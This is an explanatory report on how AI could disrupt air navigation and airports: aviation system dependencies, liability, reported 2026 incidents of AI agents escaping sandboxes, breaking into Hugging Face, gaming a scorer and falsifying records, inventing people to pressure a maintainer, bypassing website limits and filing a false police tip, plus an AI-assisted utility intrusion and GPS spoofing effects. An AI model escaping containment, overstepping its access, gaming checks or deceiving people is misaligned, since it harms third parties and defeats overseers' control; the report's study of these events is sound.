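# AI disruption of air navigation and airport systems, and who would be responsible

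## What do aircraft and airports rely on, and where could an AI interfere?

AI disruption of air navigation and airport systems means an artificial intelligence (AI) system interfering with the signals, data or computers that flights depend on. This might happen because someone used an AI as a weapon, because an AI acted on its own, or by mistake. As of early December 2026, no AI is known to have deliberately disrupted aviation. But radio jammers, criminals, software faults and at least one accident by a technician have all disrupted flights, and an AI could in principle disrupt them through the same systems.

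Aircraft and airports rely on many systems that depend on one another. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, says much of the industry's exposure to attack comes from the connections between computers on board and computers on the ground.

### One flight, from planning to gate

Hours before an airliner flies from Seattle to New York, for example, a dispatcher at the airline picks its route, altitude and fuel load. The planning software often comes from an outside supplier, such as Jeppesen. In November 2022, criminals hit Jeppesen with ransomware (software that locks up computers until the owner pays), which delayed flights at several airlines, according to Ma's *Turbulence Ahead* (2025).

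The dispatcher also needs data on winds at cruising height, storms, icing, and fog at the destination. In the United States, most forecasts come from the National Weather Service, a government agency, and an American and a British centre supply airlines worldwide with forecasts of wind at altitude. A flight waits if the data don't arrive, but if the data are wrong it may leave with too little fuel or head for a storm. Pilots can check the data against their own weather radar.

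Before departure, pilots read notices called NOTAMs, which warn of hazards such as a closed runway. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them. The FAA regulates aviation and is also the country's air navigation service provider, which means it runs air traffic control. In Britain, NATS, a company separate from the regulator, runs air traffic control. When the NOTAM system failed in 2023 and departures stopped across the United States, people feared a cyberattack until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

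The airline then files its flight plan with the FAA's en route automation system, ERAM, in a format set out by the FAA (2025). ERAM's computers also drive the screens that controllers at 20 regional centres use to keep aircraft apart, as GPS World's *FAA hits milestone for NextGen air traffic control* describes. The FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* gives their capacity as 1,900 aircraft at a time and data from 64 radars. If flight-plan processing fails, aircraft stay on the ground, and separation in the air depends on the same computers.

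Airlines, the airport and outside suppliers share the computers used for check-in and baggage handling. The conveyors and sorters run on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, as opposed to office computers. Seattle's airport lost many of these systems to ransomware in August 2024. Ma reports that staff handled over 7,000 bags manually and issued paper boarding passes, and that most systems were working again within a week.

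At larger airports the crew receives its clearance by data link, which carries text messages between aircraft and the ground over commercial networks. After that, most instructions come by voice radio. If data link fails, the crew goes back to voice. If voice fails on a single aircraft, the pilots follow fixed procedures, so controllers know what to expect. The danger is greater if a whole centre loses its radios, because a controller may then see two aircraft converging and have no quick way to warn either.

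Aircraft in flight rely mainly on satellite navigation (GNSS), which finds position and time from satellite signals. The American system, GPS, belongs to the US military. The signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, which leaves them open to jamming (drowning out a signal so that receivers lose it) and spoofing (sending a false signal that receivers accept as real). Aviation receivers check the satellites against one another. A receiver needs five in view to detect that one is faulty and six to exclude it and carry on, according to *ENR 4.1 Navigation Aids*, part of the FAA's manual for pilots. Designers built this check to catch faulty satellites, and a set of forged signals that agree with each other may well get through it.

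The two older ways to navigate are inertial navigation and ground beacons. Inertial navigation works out position from the aircraft's motion, which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure on board. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its error grows by something like a nautical mile an hour. Of the ground beacons, a VOR gives the aircraft its bearing and a DME gives its distance. To measure distance, the aircraft sends a pair of pulses, the DME beacon replies, and equipment on board converts the round-trip time into miles. Near the runway, an instrument landing system guides the aircraft down along two radio beams.

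The FAA is shutting down some VOR radio beacons as traffic moves to satellite navigation, but it is keeping enough that an aircraft anywhere in the 48 contiguous states is within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. Airlines must also carry a means of navigation that does not depend on GPS. This rule, which the FAA links to the growing number of interference events, guards against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup, as when one jammer blocks two GPS receivers. However, the FAA lets operators count two GPS-based systems as independent more than 50 nautical miles offshore, because it considers interference unlikely there. Some private aircraft are not required to carry VOR equipment, and those without it cannot use the beacons.

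Controllers track the flight using radar and ADS-B. Ground radar measures the aircraft's position independently. With ADS-B, the aircraft broadcasts its own position about once a second to controllers and nearby aircraft. That position comes from satellite navigation, so a spoofer who misleads the crew can also mislead everyone receiving the broadcast. Controllers can check the broadcast against radar where they have it, but there is often no radar coverage over oceans and remote land.

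The table lists the operators in the United States and distinguishes systems that stop working from systems that keep running on false information.

| System | Who runs it | If it stops | If it is wrong and people trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-plan processing | FAA | Delay | Mostly delay |
| Notices to pilots | FAA | Delay | Safety |
| Weather data | National Weather Service and private suppliers | Delay | Safety |
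| Satellite navigation | US military (GPS) | Mostly delay, if the aircraft has a backup | Safety |
| Ground beacons | Mostly the FAA | Delay, unless GPS is out too | Safety |
| Inertial navigation | The airline, on board | Little, while other aids work | Safety, above all over oceans |
| Radar and controllers' screens | FAA | Safety at first, then delay | Safety |
| ADS-B | Each aircraft sends; the FAA receives, through a contractor | Delay, where there is radar | Safety |
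| Voice radio | FAA, over a contractor's network | Safety at first, then delay | Safety |
| Data link | FAA, over commercial networks | Delay | Safety |
| Check-in and baggage | Airlines, airports and suppliers | Delay | Mostly delay |

### Safety and delay

A failure threatens safety when it makes aircraft more likely to collide, hit the ground or run short of fuel. It causes delay when flights wait, divert or are cancelled. Ma puts the cost of delays from weather, breakdowns, accidents and similar causes at $33 billion for 2019. Much of air traffic control's response to trouble is based on the fact that aircraft can wait all night at the gate but not in the air.

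When controllers lose something they need, they keep flights safe by delaying them. The bluntest way to do this is a ground stop, which keeps departing aircraft on the ground while those in the air continue and land. On 13 November 2026, a badly installed router disturbed radio and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air and landed safely, but the disruption contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

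Only people who know that something is wrong can make that bargain. A dead screen is obvious, but a plausible false position or a forecast with the wrong wind is not, which is why the last column of the table is so much worse than the one before it. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) listed spoofed flight data, malicious software and insecure suppliers among the ways to attack an aircraft's own electronics. It found no reports of a successful attack on those electronics up to then.

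### Four ways an AI could be involved

In the simplest case, a person uses AI to carry out an attack. A criminal gang might have a model search a supplier's network for a way in, and then lock an airport's baggage computers for ransom. The gang alone chooses the aim, and the AI provides speed, or skills the gang lacks.

An AI agent might also interfere without being told to. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or using websites. Suppose a travel company uses one to rebook stranded passengers. The agent gets round a block on an airline's website and sends so many requests that check-in goes down, which nobody intended. Milder behaviour of this sort has already occurred, though not in aviation as far as is known. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's model,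 Claude, working around restrictions to reach data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

An AI component can also make mistakes at the job it was installed to do. The FAA has used an AI tool called SMART nationwide since 10 November 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, routes, traffic and staffing to predict congestion and suggest other routes. SMART is an advisory system, which means a person must accept its recommendations before they take effect. If it misjudged a line of thunderstorms and people accepted its advice, dozens of flights might converge on the same closing gap in the storms. iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop* reports that some members of Congress have voiced concern that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information".

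Finally, someone may feed an AI component false data or take it over. If aircraft positions were forged, the same routing tool could work correctly and still recommend something dangerous. An intruder could also change its settings so that it favours bad routes.

These may all look alike from the cockpit, and they can combine, as when an attacker uses one AI to forge the data that misleads another. The hardest distinction is between an agent that interferes and a component that errs. A workable test is whether the harmful act was part of its assigned task. For example, a routing tool that gave bad advice would be making a mistake, but it would be interfering if it began altering flight plans when its job was only to suggest routes.

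### Causing harm, being to blame and having to pay

The November ground stop shows how these three can differ. The FAA's head told Congress that a technician working for the contractor L3Harris had pushed ahead with installing the router even though it would not configure properly. If he had stopped, thousands of flights would have left on time, so his act was a cause of the delays.

It is less clear whether the technician was morally responsible. On most philosophical accounts, blame requires some control over one's actions and either some grasp of where they may lead or a blameworthy failure to find out. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that he did not know the fibre line he was connecting to had a fault. One can fault both the technician for pressing on and whoever designed a network that a single router in Arkansas could bring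 down.

Legal liability is a separate matter and determines who must pay for harm or otherwise put it right. It can rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, or it can be strict, which means no one has to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, a company may owe money for something that was nobody's fault. It is also possible for a person to be to blame when no rule makes them pay.

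If an AI agent had done what the technician did, it would have caused the ground stop just as he did, but blame and liability would be harder to assign. It is doubtful that present AI systems can deserve blame, and nobody can sue one, so any liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. That could be the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the body that gave it access, but it is also possible that none of them would be liable. A smaller version of this problem has already arisen at check-in. In November 2026 United Airlines moved to keep customers' AI agents out of its booking systems, partly because check-in requires a human to confirm that the bags hold no explosives or other banned items. An agent can tick that box, but then it is hard to say who gave the assurance. Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert quoted by Burg (2026) in *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use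 Of AI Agents In Booking Flights*, also saw uncertainty about who is responsible for what an agent agrees to.

### Has it happened?

Some have suggested that AI has already disrupted airports. In September 2025, ransomware hit check-in and baggage software from the supplier Collins Aerospace and caused delays at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Kazinform's headline was *European airports disrupted by AI ransomware attack*, but the EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed only that ransomware was used. The talk of AI came from Christian Perry, whose company sells AI detection. His remarks in WGCU's *Detection expert says hackers likely used AI to penetrate airport system* (2025) concern what AI could do for hackers in general and offer no evidence from this attack. Even if he was right, people carried out the attack and used AI to do it.

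The November 2026 ground stop raised suspicion again because it came three days after SMART went nationwide. Officials and the tool's developer say SMART played no part, and the router accounts for the failure without it. *Mullin* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the US Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested AI as a cause of that month's run of outages. This is very weak evidence, because he was passing on the hunch of an unnamed acquaintance in the technology industry. He also said there was no sign of a cyberattack.

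Incidents with AI agents are better documented, and none so far has a known link to aviation. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. Outside investigators found further activity aimed at the education, justice and commerce departments and at several states, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. None of those named is an aviation body. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its own cases, some of them government agencies, so outsiders cannot rule out that one involved aviation. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal.

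## What have AI agents been able to do against critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society can least do without, such as power, water, communications and transport, including air traffic control and large airports. No AI agent is publicly known to have taken control of physical equipment at a real utility or airport. But in 2026 agents broke into ordinary computers at several real organisations, mostly without anyone asking them to, and many of the systems that flights depend on use the same kind of computer.

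### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. The agents got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

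OpenAI gave access to outside investigators from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

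OpenAI had come close to catching this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but let it run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which wiped an earlier message board whose importance the people in charge had not understood. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

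Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the exercises that came up on the board were among those 198. METR's investigators read the reasoning that agents write out as they work, and found that the agents had soon worked out the flags without doing the exercises but expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained that way. The agents appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. OpenAI and METR both report that many agents already had the right flag, which fits METR's explanation better. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag, so the effort gained nothing.

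Hugging Face became a target because agents guessed that it might hold something useful for an unrelated task. An airline's software supplier could in principle become a target for the same reason. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task or unauthorised, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack gained momentum, more than 90% took part. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records that METR examined also contained entries the agents had falsified. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the scorer and gave little thought to people.

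A smaller incident from the same summer may be more relevant to airports. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents sent so much traffic through an internal OpenAI service that it stopped working. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any agent was trying to crash it. A travel company's rebooking agent that overloaded an airline's check-in system would cause damage in much the same way.

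METR's access was good but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. There was so much material that the team had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to review it. METR took no payment, and it states that it disclosed in the text any important cuts OpenAI made.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have flagged the behaviour, but METR did not set out to check this. The company still called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar ability soon. However, Hugging Face is a software business, and the break-in does not show whether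 the same agents could have operated a pumping station or runway lights.

### Agents that reached real people and public agencies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in late July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Companies build open-source code into their products, so malicious code of this sort could reach firms the agent had never come across.

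AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. AISI found no resulting harm, but it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or whether the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look unsolvable within the rules, much as happened at OpenAI. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks cannot fully explain the behaviour.

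Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed its records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a wider search turned up an internet connection left open by a configuration error. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The website's owner has the same problem whether the agent mistook the site for a practice target or knowingly defied its instructions.

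The uninstructed conduct in Anthropic's October 2026 report was milder, and some of it took place on federal, state and local agency websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations there. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In two cases, models obtained public data without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

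In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to the police page about the case. In the tip form, it claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it.

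Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged the impact of its cases minimal and did not name the outside organisations because some of them asked it not to. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The White House announced that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents.

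### A water utility in Mexico

The case closest to critical infrastructure was an attack by a person using AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data, using Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written attack programs.

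In January 2026, an attacker who already had access to the utility's office network told Claude to gather information across it. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems and rated it a valuable target, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude then tried to log in to the server but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the utility's operational technology.

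AI mostly made the attacker faster. Tools that would once have taken days or weeks to develop took hours, as did spotting the industrial link. Anybody could have looked up the techniques. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to play up the threat and to advise that firewalls and password changes are no longer enough. That makes it easier to believe Dragos when it reports that current models bring no new abilities specific to industrial equipment, and that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* also describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but it draws on Dragos's work, so it adds little independent support.

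### Tests on simulated industrial networks

AISI has built two practice networks, or cyber ranges, to test how far an AI agent can get when nobody stops it. One imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, called Cooling Tower, imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. Each doubling of the computing power used in an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount.

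In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could not finish the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck on the parts that involve ordinary IT, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the office network in 6. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, so these results are already dated.

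AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models finish nearly all of them.

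The ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they are small, the agent starts with network access, no defenders are watching, and the agent is not penalized for triggering alarms. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-defended system.

### Why industrial equipment is harder

A hacker who can take over one company's mail server can probably take over another's, because offices run much the same software. Operational technology varies far more from site to site. Controllers exchange readings and commands in specialised formats such as Modbus and DNP3. An intruder who can send a valid command still has to know what it will do to the pumps or conveyors at that site, and which safety mechanisms it will trigger. The equipment is also usually on a separate network, which the intruder has to get into first.

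Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency (*SoK*, 2026). They conclude that some AI-assisted techniques may carry over from office systems to industrial ones, but that an attacker still needs knowledge of the protocols, the physical process and the particular site. AI makes that knowledge easier to acquire. The Monterrey case fits this well, since Claude supplied the industrial knowledge that the attacker lacked but still did not get in.

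The review also found that the evidence was strongest for attacks in which AI assists a person, and weaker for attacks that AI carries out entirely on its own. Its search ended in January 2026, before the events at OpenAI. Those events have made the finding out of date for office and cloud systems, but it still looks right for industrial equipment.

Thapa and colleagues also consider how an attacker could cause harm without accessing the grid's controls. In one hypothetical scenario, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Evidence on how AI failures spread from one system to another is thin, with only 23 of the 226 sources bearing on it.

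The difficulty of attacking industrial equipment helps protect baggage sorters and ground beacons, but it does little for check-in, flight-planning software or the database of notices to pilots, which are closer to the office systems that agents have already shown they can enter. Attackers can also sometimes stop a machine without understanding it. The ransomware at Seattle's airport stopped baggage systems, and that kind of attack requires no knowledge of conveyors. Making a system subtly wrong is more dangerous and probably takes much more knowledge. Notices and weather data may be an exception, because a false entry there can be a few plausible words or numbers.

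### Does success in tests mean harm in practice?

Official warnings have so far focused on basic precautions. AISI urges organisations to install security updates, control access, keep logs and check code from outside. It adds that the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have jointly called for action in this area. AISI's own incident gave it a reason for urgency. In several of the cases, the difference between failure and success was small and depended more on an alert person than on any technical barrier.

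The test results are not a reliable forecast of real attacks. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were assigned exercises that involved breaking into software, and they ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that agents using an enormous amount of reasoning drove its incident, and a criminal would have to pay for that computing. Gaining access to a system is also different from damaging it. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide access to its systems, but the published accounts describe no lasting breakdown of its service, and the company cut them off on 13 July.

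Some of these doubts have weakened during 2026. Hugging Face was a live business that had given the agents no access, so agents have now succeeded outside practice networks, although how well the company was defended is a separate question. The absence of safeguards is also only partly reassuring, because the attacker in Mexico did a great deal of damage with commercial models. A similar attacker who got into an airline's or airport's office network could expect the same help in finding the most important systems. Whether the attacker could do more than delay flights would depend on what those systems were connected to and how soon someone noticed.

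## What happens to flights when satellite navigation is jammed or faked?

People already disrupt satellite navigation every day. Armed forces jam and spoof GPS signals to throw off drones and missiles, and airliners passing nearby receive the same interference. Nobody has publicly linked this interference to an AI. But a receiver reacts the same way whoever sends the interfering signal, so these events are the best evidence of what an AI could do to flights by the same means.

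### Why the signals are easy to overpower

GPS signals are faint because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer or spoofer on the ground is far closer, so its signal can easily be stronger. Aircraft are affected more than other users because radio signals travel in straight lines and more transmitters have a clear path to an aircraft at altitude, according to the *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS.

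A receiver finds its position by timing the signals from several satellites. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the receiver must also work out the exact time. Position and time come from the same calculation, so a false signal can corrupt both.

Crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment stops working. Spoofing is the greater risk because it can take longer to detect, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety regulator. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

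### How one false position spreads

An airliner uses GPS for much more than navigation. The receiver sends its position and time to other equipment on board, so any error in that data reaches the other equipment too.

The flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, blends GPS with inertial navigation and ground beacons. If it takes in a false GPS position, the aircraft's symbol can jump miles across the pilots' map, and the autopilot may turn to rejoin a route that the aircraft never left. Some aircraft are less affected than others. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from OPSGROUP, a membership group for international flight operations, shows an Airbus A320 near Baghdad whose navigation computer kept the right position while its GPS was wrong. But in the first wave of spoofing, over northern Iraq in September 2023, some crews could no longer navigate on their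 own and needed headings from controllers.

GPS also sets the aircraft's clock. A jump in the time or date can disrupt fuel calculations and cause the data link to discard messages from controllers, presumably because their time stamps no longer make sense. Ground systems that take their time from satellites can go wrong too.

The terrain warning system causes the most concern. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and calls out "pull up" if a mountain seems to be ahead. If the position is false, it checks the wrong part of the map. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes how the alarm sounded on an American Airlines Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan in March 2024. The captain knew the alarm was false because no mountain is that high.

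Other crews have obeyed such alarms. EASA reports that some climbed steeply without first coordinating with controllers. This is risky because the equipment gives terrain warnings priority over warnings about nearby aircraft. A crew climbing in response to a false terrain warning could be heading toward another aircraft and get the warning about it only after the terrain warning.

The terrain warning system can also fail to warn pilots when a mountain is ahead. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 participants from across the industry, found that terrain warnings may not work properly after spoofing, even when GPS has returned. Participants feared that pilots would get used to false alarms and that crashes into high ground, which took decades to make rare, would become more common. In Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*,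 one airline pilot said that crews sometimes silence the terrain alarm by switching it off.

The aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts may also give the false position or stop altogether. Both are among the effects that could lead to a mid-air collision, according to the *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

Navigation problems can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. IATA looked at about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A spoofed receiver may also appear to work normally while it still holds false data, then give a wrong position hours later, perhaps during the approach to land. Controllers may therefore leave more space around a flight crossing the Atlantic if it met interference earlier near the Black Sea, and keep it off the busiest and most efficient tracks.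 These precautions can delay the flight.

Pilots still have control of the aircraft when this happens. According to Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), written for EASA, the main effects are extra work and uncertainty, especially in bad weather or crowded airspace. At first, a crew may not know whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects all the aircraft around them.

### How many flights meet interference?

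In April 2026, about 900 flights a day encountered GPS interference, according to Benoit Figuet, a researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences whom Hunt interviewed. Figuet's company runs GPSWise, a website that tracks interference.

Counts of this kind usually rely on ADS-B broadcasts, which include a rating from 0 to 11 of how exact the aircraft's position is. EASA (2026) looks for places where several aircraft that had been sending good ratings begin to send poor ones. To find spoofing, it looks for jumps in position that no aircraft could make. This works without anyone filing a report, but it may miss a false position that moves believably.

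OPSGROUP used data from the same Zurich researchers to estimate that 41,000 flights were spoofed between 15 July and 15 August 2024, or roughly 1,300 a day. Figuet's later figure, about a third lower, is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk, because OPSGROUP's estimate covers only spoofing while Figuet was speaking of interference in general. The pattern can also change from week to week.

OPSGROUP's figures for early 2024 are also inconsistent. *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024) gives 200 spoofed flights a day for January to March and 900 for April to June. The workgroup's report, published two months later, gives 300 a day for both quarters and reports a 500% rise since then. The steep growth is probably real, but the percentage is too uncertain to quote.

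Another widely used figure comes from IATA, which counted 36,253 airline reports of interference from January 2023 to September 2024, 25,756 of them about jamming and 10,497 about spoofing. The figure is often wrongly attributed to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation body. Faqir (2025) presented it in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* at an ICAO regional meeting in Doha.

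Over the same months, equipment on board aircraft recorded 998,073 losses of GPS signal. That is about 80 recorded losses per 1,000 flights, compared with 0.77 reports, or roughly a hundred to one. A flight can lose the signal several times, and solar storms or faulty equipment can also cause a loss, but the main reason for the gap is probably that crews seldom report something so routine.

EASA guidance now lets airlines skip reports of jamming that had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden to file and analysts learned little from them. EASA still wants every spoofing event reported. A drop in jamming reports may therefore mean only that airlines are skipping the ones they no longer have to file.

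Latvia's air navigation service provider recorded 26 cases of satellite navigation interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to the news site bb.lv (2026). The table shows these totals alongside IATA's rates, which are based on data from aircraft.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases in Latvian airspace (bb.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
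| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

IATA's rate has nearly doubled, while Latvia's total has risen almost fiftyfold. Latvia borders Russia, and its provider thinks the war in Ukraine is the most likely cause. Latvia recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. IATA's yearly rates are well below the 80 per 1,000 that Faqir presented for much of the same period, so IATA must have changed its definition or its sample of flights. All these series show a sharp rise up to 2024, and the more recent figures suggest that growth has slowed.

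The problem now reaches well beyond the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA ranked the airspace controlled from Ankara as the worst affected, followed by Yangon in Myanmar and Lahore in Pakistan.

Nearly all the spoofing that OPSGROUP studied came from armed forces, and the group found no case of anyone targeting a particular civil aircraft. The statistics therefore describe a side effect of military spoofing and are a poor guide to what someone trying to harm flights could do.

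### Denver, Dallas and the Netherlands

Two American airports had serious interference in 2022. At Denver, jamming made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected safety systems on board, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Around Dallas, interference that GAO attributes to spoofing confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots there relied instead on ground beacons and directions from controllers using radar.

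GAO calls both events attacks but names no attacker and gives no motive. That label calls for caution because the same article describes a truck driver who accidentally disturbed GPS equipment at Newark airport in 2012 by driving past. The effects at Denver and Dallas are well established, but it is not established that anyone meant to disturb flights.

In November 2026, about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for some 20 minutes, according to GPSWise. Only seven crews bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported it, a small example of why reports and tracking data differ so much. All seven landed safely using other equipment. The Dutch air navigation service provider considers jamming likely and says there was no danger. The Dutch authority for digital infrastructure is investigating.

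One analysis placed the possible source of the disruption at sea, north of the island of Texel, where six Russian-flagged ships were sailing at the time. Nobody has established that any of them was responsible (IO+, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, 2026).

### The Azerbaijan Airlines crash

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny in Russia crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Hunt's summary of the preliminary report that Kazakhstan's transport ministry published in February 2025, the pilots lost GPS near Grozny and reported "pull up" warnings. Fog made it hard to land using beacons, and after two failed attempts they turned back towards Baku. On the way the aircraft lost its main flight controls, and it crashed while attempting an emergency landing.

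The interference did not cause the loss of control. In October 2025 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that Russian air defences had fired missiles at a Ukrainian drone and that the missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

Figuet argues that interference still contributed, because without it the crew could have landed at Grozny. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, thinks the aircraft would very probably have been on the ground an hour earlier. These views are plausible, but they are the opinions of two outside experts, not findings of the Kazakh investigators. Fog also contributed, since in clear weather the crew would not have needed GPS or the beacons to find the runway.

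### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance left Roswell, New Mexico, with two pilots and two flight nurses aboard, to collect a patient from nearby Ruidoso. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, as it had announced in a notice to pilots.

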